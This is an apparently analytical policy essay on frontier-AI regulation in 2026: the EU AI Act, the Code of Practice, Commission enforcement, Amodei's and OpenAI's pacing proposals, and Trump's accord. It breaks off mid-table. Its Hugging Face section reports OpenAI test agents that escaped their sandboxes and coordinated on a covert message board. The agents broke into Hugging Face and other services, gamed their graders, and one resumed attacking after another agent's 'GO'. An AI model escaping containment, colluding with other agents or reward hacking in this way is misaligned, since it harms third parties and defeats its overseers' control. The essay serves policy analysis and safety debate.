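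The dates in the right-hand column are new. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The package moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and the deadline for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's main justification for the delay was that technical standards were late, so companies could not be sure how to comply.

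Under pressure over costs, the EU retreated from the rules that affect the most companies but kept its rules for frontier models. Its one concession on the frontier rules came earlier, and gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 sets out a short list of duties but does not define an adequate evaluation or an acceptable level of risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns those duties into a procedure. A developer that has signed the safety and security chapter and is about to train a frontier model would go through it roughly as follows.

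1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which the Act itself requires. Within another four weeks it adopts a safety framework, which sets out when it will test the model, what level of risk it will accept and who decides.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others specific to the model.
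3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. The testers must try seriously to draw out the model's full abilities, since a lazy test makes any model look safe.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or stop.
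5. It applies safeguards, such as filtering the training data, monitoring use or giving access to a few trusted customers first. It also protects the model's weights against outside thieves and its own insiders.
6. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, which explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.
7. After release it monitors the model, updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and reports serious incidents. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, with the shorter limits for infrastructure failures and security breaches.

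The fourth step resembles the release ban in California's vetoed bill, which SB 53 dropped. However, the developer sets its own limits, and no official has to approve the framework or the report before release.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are binding. A developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with them. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that does not must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission therefore mainly has to check whether a signatory followed the Code's steps, but it must first decide whether a non-signatory's own method is good enough. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

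A company that signs the Code of Practice can still be found in breach of the Act. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that meet a European technical standard, although the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes regulators as assuming that a company that follows the Code meets the law.

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU.

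### What the Commission has done since August 2026

In the first year of the duties, the AI Office could receive information from developers and discuss their practices, but it could not punish them. It still prefers these "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission says that where they are not enough, it can now request information, request access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

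An implementing regulation in force since 10 August strengthens enforcement. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators' access can include source code, weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

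The first requests for information went out in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of advanced models and concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues. Most of the requests were therefore about copyright and transparency, and they were only a preliminary step, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) noted.

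The harder cases concern OpenAI, over the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

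The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company.

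### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Act may not cover these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejects this, saying the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

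The Commission can reasonably argue that Article 55 covers risks that arise before a model is released. The *EU AI Act* requires developers to assess systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, and the word "development" would add little if nothing before release counted. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

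Another official gave a narrower reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Under this reading, the Commission could impose penalties after an escape but could not enforce the precautions that might have prevented it. That would be a serious weakness in a law meant to deal with loss of control, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

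### Whether Brussels can and will use its powers

The AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Estimates of the whole office range from about 125 to more than 140 people, only some of whom work on frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

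In November, Pour Demain and other safety advocates, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. According to Uuk's newsletter, they also wanted the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. Regnier has said publicly that the rules are "fully fit for purpose". The Commission has put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is closer to what the advocates want than that remark suggests, but it has not yet shown that it will do more than ask questions.

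Politics may limit enforcement more than staffing does. According to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, an EU official said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

### Do the rules cost too much?

Many European companies have opposed the Act, citing its cost. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The EU later delayed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose ones.

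The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models, so they cover high-risk uses. The Commission's original proposal estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, gave much higher estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent, and cost a small company with one high-risk product up to €400,000.

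Most of the difference comes from the assumptions. Mueller's €400,000 is roughly the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch and running it for a year. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had produced the underlying figures for the Commission, replied that he had treated a worst case as typical. Many companies already have such a system, and the researchers expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk.

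Mueller's figure can still serve as a rough benchmark for frontier developers. Testing a frontier model for loss of control costs far more than documenting a recruitment tool, so the table below also shows €20 million, which assumes a cost 50 times as high. The largest budget in the table is €1 billion, because Ben Cottier and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the biggest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

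| Cost of the training run | Compliance at €400,000 | Compliance at €20 million |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 0.04% | 2% |
| €100 million | 0.4% | 20% |
| €10 million | 4% | 200% |

Even the higher figure is small for the largest developers, which supports the usual reply to the cost objection that the duties for frontier models fall on a few very rich companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counted only "a handful" of developers of such models.

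In the bottom row, a model at the EU's threshold costs about $10 million to train, using the earlier example's price of $1 per 10^18 operations. A young company that has just crossed the threshold could spend more on compliance than on computing. The Code reduces this burden by allowing smaller companies simpler ways to comply, but a fixed threshold will cover more of them as computing gets cheaper. This is a good reason to raise the threshold, but a much weaker reason to exempt the leading companies.

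Delaying a release could also cost a developer more than the paperwork does. If a new model would earn €100 million a month in Europe, a one-month delay to finish the tests would cost five times the €20 million in the table. Some of this delay is intended by the law, since a developer that finds an unacceptable risk is supposed to wait.

### Has European law driven AI away?

The duties for frontier models are too recent for anyone to have separated their effect on investment from that of other changes in 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2026) mentioned record investment in AI infrastructure inside the EU just as enforcement began. This counts against the claim that the rules simply drive investment away, but companies choose data centre sites for their electricity, land and subsidies, and investment might have been higher without the Act.

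Meta and Apple have both held AI products back from Europe. This was a real loss to European users, but the systemic-risk duties did not cause it. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute was largely about using people's data for training. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU until spring 2025 because of a dispute about opening its devices to rivals, and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

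The best measurements are of the effects of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million Android apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the market and halved the arrival of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent in the short run. The market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, which benefited Google.

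This is strong evidence that European digital law can suppress new products and favour large incumbents, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, including one-person app makers who could not afford a lawyer. It is closer to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which also reach many small suppliers and which the Omnibus postponed. For the frontier rules, the GDPR studies mainly point to a risk for companies just above the threshold.

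Another problem with the claim that the Act drives development abroad is that its rules for models depend on where a developer sells. A laboratory that moves from Paris to San Francisco must still follow them if it wants European customers. It can avoid them only by keeping the model out of the EU. Europeans would then lose access, which is a real drawback, though the EU does not always cause the delays they face. The EU took months to get access to test Anthropic's Mythos model, The New Indian Express reported, and that delay followed export-control orders from Washington.

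## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and developers' calls to be regulated

The break-in that drew investigators in Sacramento and Brussels began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent (a model that acts on a computer as well as writing text) has to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned down the models' safeguards to see the most they could do. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes.

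The agents escaped, and some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. By the end of November, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed limits on their own industry.

### From a test to a break-in

The trouble started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, during training, agents found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared internal system, and then found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later ran the security response did not know about the notes or understand what they meant. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage in the system. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board the agents had made there, and restarted the tests. The agents had made a new message board by 8 July.

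Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Some of the exercises may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began to search elsewhere. On 9 July one of them took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, but found nothing useful. Others inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and on 11 July they entered its production systems.

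Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. Some had read the public documentation for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how an agent had found the flag. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and took no further part. One stopped because it had no authority to attack a real company, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

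### Who noticed, and what it cost

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through monitoring software that uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, and reported it to law enforcement. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after its agents had spent most of a week breaking into OpenAI's research network as well. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

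According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days and consisted of 17,613 actions. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of those days, until the company cut their access on 13 July.

The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download. OpenAI also found that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services, and reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test it had no part in. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its chief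 executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences. Hugging Face, the victim of the accident, was in a weak position because this request relied on OpenAI's goodwill.

Hugging Face's analysis of the attack complicates the argument about open-weight models. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

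Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they looked much less closely at the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI chose to let them in. METR has since called for independent investigations after such failures, according to The Decoder.

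Anthropic, a leading developer that markets itself as cautious, had made a mistake similar to OpenAI's. The three intrusions by its models that drew questions from Brussels also happened during cybersecurity tests, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report that cites The Hill.

Lawmakers reacted within days, though not very precisely. On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the intrusion as an example of the danger. Yet the bill requires developers to report incidents only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. OpenAI could have argued that the rule did not cover the very case its sponsors cited. (They had drafted the bill before anyone disclosed the intrusion.)

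### How far this was a loss of control

The agents plainly acted against their operators' intentions. It is less clear whether OpenAI was unable to correct or stop them, and if it was, this lasted only for a while. OpenAI's clean-up in early July failed, since the agents rebuilt their message board within days, but OpenAI did not yet understand what it was cleaning up. Once it understood, it stopped the tests and locked the research model away, and its account describes no agent resisting. The outcome looks like a "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed.

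OpenAI attributes most of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and the incident also does not show that the models had a lasting ambition of their own. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. Some agents, however, stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which is harder to classify as cheating. This is closer to what misalignment theorists have long predicted, that systems with ordinary goals will seek power as a means of achieving them. But these agents had been assigned to hack, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of agents that do accounts or book travel.

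The intrusion also provides little evidence about the products people use. When OpenAI reran the exercises with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. But a frontier model spends a long time in training and testing before it gets those protections. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not used it in these tests. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

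The failure was preventable, because OpenAI had monitoring that worked but left it off. That a leading company did this is the strongest argument the incident offers for a binding rule. Although no law required it to make either change, OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of its more capable models that use tools, and it has paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, at what it calls significant cost.

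### Cheating beyond the break-in

A single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI found other elaborate cheats when it reviewed its training records using monitoring software that it had improved with hindsight. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package considered whether copying the original was allowed, then exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the program into its answer and earned a high reward.

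The search also turned up rare cases of agents communicating during training even though they had no tools for teamwork. The more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from other exercises in which it had trained agents to work together. If so, teaching agents to cooperate in those exercises led them to do it where OpenAI had forbidden it. OpenAI proposed this explanation after the event, and testing it properly would require a comparison with a model that never had the teamwork training.

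The agents behind the break-in had also spent an unusually large amount of computation on reasoning, and some agents tried riskier things as they reasoned for longer. A short test that uses little computation could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when an agent keeps going, which is a problem for any law that relies on testing.

A low rate may not be enough where many agents work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 agents each have a 1 percent chance of cheating, independently of one another. The expected number of cheats is 200 × 0.01, or 2, and the chance of at least one is

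1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. In July one agent's discovery could reach the others through the message board. Where that can happen, a reassuring figure for the single agent tells a regulator little about the group.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said publicly that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Both remarks appear in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary. Alberto observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation did much to bring worries about AI safety to a mass audience.

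Coxon was reporting what colleagues believe, while Hubinger gave a personal estimate over a longer period. As Trent quotes them, neither gave a method that others could check, so the objection that such probabilities are too poorly supported to guide policy still applies. The remarks do show that people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously and said so despite some harm to their employer. Neither offered a plan for a law or for an agreement among companies, but Anthropic's chief executive did a few days later.

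### What Amodei would make law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first, based on what Anthropic and other developers had reported about their own work, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believed researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that even a year or two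 of extra time could greatly reduce the risk.

As a first step, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and he wanted governments to require it of the other companies. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could enter offices, use internal systems and publish their findings, within some confidentiality limits. The second step was an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. He left the third step, coordination with China and other authoritarian states, to governments.

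The first essay asked for little new law and relied mostly on one company's promise and a hoped-for agreement among several. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the essay's proposal and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

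By 30 November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for it and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The table draws on Diario TI's summary in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would require of frontier companies | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally; report serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
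| Testing and audit | Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders; regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use | Tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Has begun to host them |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides, before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | Waits 14 days |
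| Pacing | Stop at set levels of capability until safety has improved to match | Has put off training its next model by at least six weeks |

The measures in the first two rows would cover unreleased models, like the one behind the intrusion. They go well beyond SB 53, and also beyond SB 1047 because they would let an official block a training run.

The newest idea is the speed limit, a waiting period between models. Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds the next without people. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. However fast the models become, a 90-day wait allows at most about four turns of the loop in a year (365 ÷ 90) and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic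 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), would allow 26. The speed limit exempts safety work and applies only to models that are much more capable, so a company might try to advance in steps too small to trigger it.

The earlier example of two competing developers suggests why Anthropic does not wait 90 days now. A company that is careful alone loses ground to one that rushes. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic also describes its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so it could drop them.

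His position on state law seems to have changed too. Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let a federal law displace state rules on the safety functions it covered. In November he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Compliance would not shield a company from lawsuits.

Amodei's proposal is weakest on its most important point, the capability levels at which companies would have to stop. He names none and leaves them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would be effective, because a company could write a risk report that complied with the law but disclosed little. He adds that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for SB 53 and another that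 it treats as the real one. He also says the voluntary promise on evaluators has slipped because full access would expose trade secrets. This is a fair criticism of the outline, but it applies more to voluntary promises than to law, since a statute could define the access and punish companies that refused it.

Others think the whole approach is too timid. Representative Greg Casar responded to the second essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers stopping AI development entirely neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that the essay asserts this belief without arguing for it, and Amodei does offer little argument for it on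 the pages where he introduces his principles.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes limits set by agreement among the laboratories, not by statute.

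Such an agreement needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words of a passage probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N before it sees them, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better predictions lower the perplexity, which reaches 1 when they are perfect.

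The measure is attractive because it gives a single number and a laboratory can take it before training a model to act as an agent. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

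The July break-in makes that last objection serious because, by OpenAI's own account, reinforcement learning had strengthened the behaviours that led to it. A ceiling on perplexity alone could therefore steer companies towards the kind of training that went wrong. A mix of measures would be harder to game, but reaching agreement on it would also be more difficult.

Even a perfect measure would not settle who enforces the limit. Shared figures make a broken promise easier to spot, which most voluntary commitments do not. But the plan as reported has no penalty for a company that breaks the limit, and each company would still gain by being the first to do so.

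### Publicity, negligence or warning

Many people read the intrusion and the appeals far less dramatically, and some think the agents were merely doing their job. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. His account is a useful corrective to talk of rebellion, but it offers limited reassurance because the theory of misalignment never required malice. In one recorded passage, an agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then gave its goal as the reason to continue.

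The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI's disclosure was advertising. He said that after a felony hack, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* also reports his point that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in, which OpenAI may not have done. Parts of OpenAI's July statement do read like a product notice. It mentions "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invites defenders to apply for access to its models. But Hugging Face found the intrusion and published it first, so OpenAI did not choose when the news came out. A publicity stunt would also be hard to reconcile with a frozen training run, a lawsuit and questions from Brussels.

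The newsletter Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the intrusion the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people would face the implications. (Its author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic.) Sceptics have a stronger case against Amodei's forecast of a hijacked internet, which extrapolates from one episode and is not backed by a published calculation in the essay's opening argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* responds to this sort of doubt by noting that critics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. That precedent is a reason not to dismiss the forecast, but it gives little support to its dates.

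The appeals met with suspicion because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Trent calls existential risk the company's marketing department, and others suspect it of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Gupta notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the second essay, so investors evidently did not expect the proposals to ruin the business. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, the company had called for legal duties before the intrusion, and Amodei's version would leave it open to lawsuits and let a regulator stop its training runs, which counts against the marketing explanation.

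Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better argument, which holds even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and Karpf asks why the industry should police itself. This is an objection to promises and private agreements among laboratories, and it gives Congress no reason to reject the parts of Amodei's plan that would give the decision to government.

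## The White House's refusal of binding rules and its voluntary accord

The federal government was best placed to act on the developers' appeals, because a federal law would bind companies in every state, but President Trump declined to do so. In September 2026 he called the danger a "hoax" and then signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives. By November he was willing to accept "guardrails" but still opposed robust regulation. He mainly argued that the government already had all the power it needed.

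### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September, Trump answered Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk in a series of social-media posts. According to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) records. (The same posts alleged a conspiracy against AI that pleased China.)

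Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They might do so because the same law would restrain their rivals, as in the earlier example of two competing developers.

Stan's *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax* (2026) reports that on 19 September Trump repeated the "hoax" charge and promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, a position that had been vacant since March. Three days later, just after leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* quotes him comparing safety advocates to people who had said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The comparison attacks the advocates' credibility but does not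 address the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed. Trump did say that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

On 29 September, a week after the speech, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch and signed the accord with six of them. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) connects the change of tone to the approaching midterm elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Administration officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Trump endorsed outside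 audits, one of the safety advocates' main ideas, but only as a voluntary commitment.

An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old legal definition for now, so in federal documents it does not mean AI that far exceeds human ability.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force has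 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It will also look at how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

Trump wants the Force to consult public-interest and religious groups as well as companies, which gives safety advocates an official way to give their views but no power. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objects to putting intelligence and defence officials in charge. Toh told the Associated Press that this treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

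Trump's position softened a little more in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant something like the voluntary accord.

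### What the accord's signatories promised

The accord is one page long. Its company signatories are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who is a large donor to a pro-Trump political committee. They start from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then describe four "layers of controls and audits". The table follows the wording in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and the analysis in The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

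| Layer | What each company should do | Who checks | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
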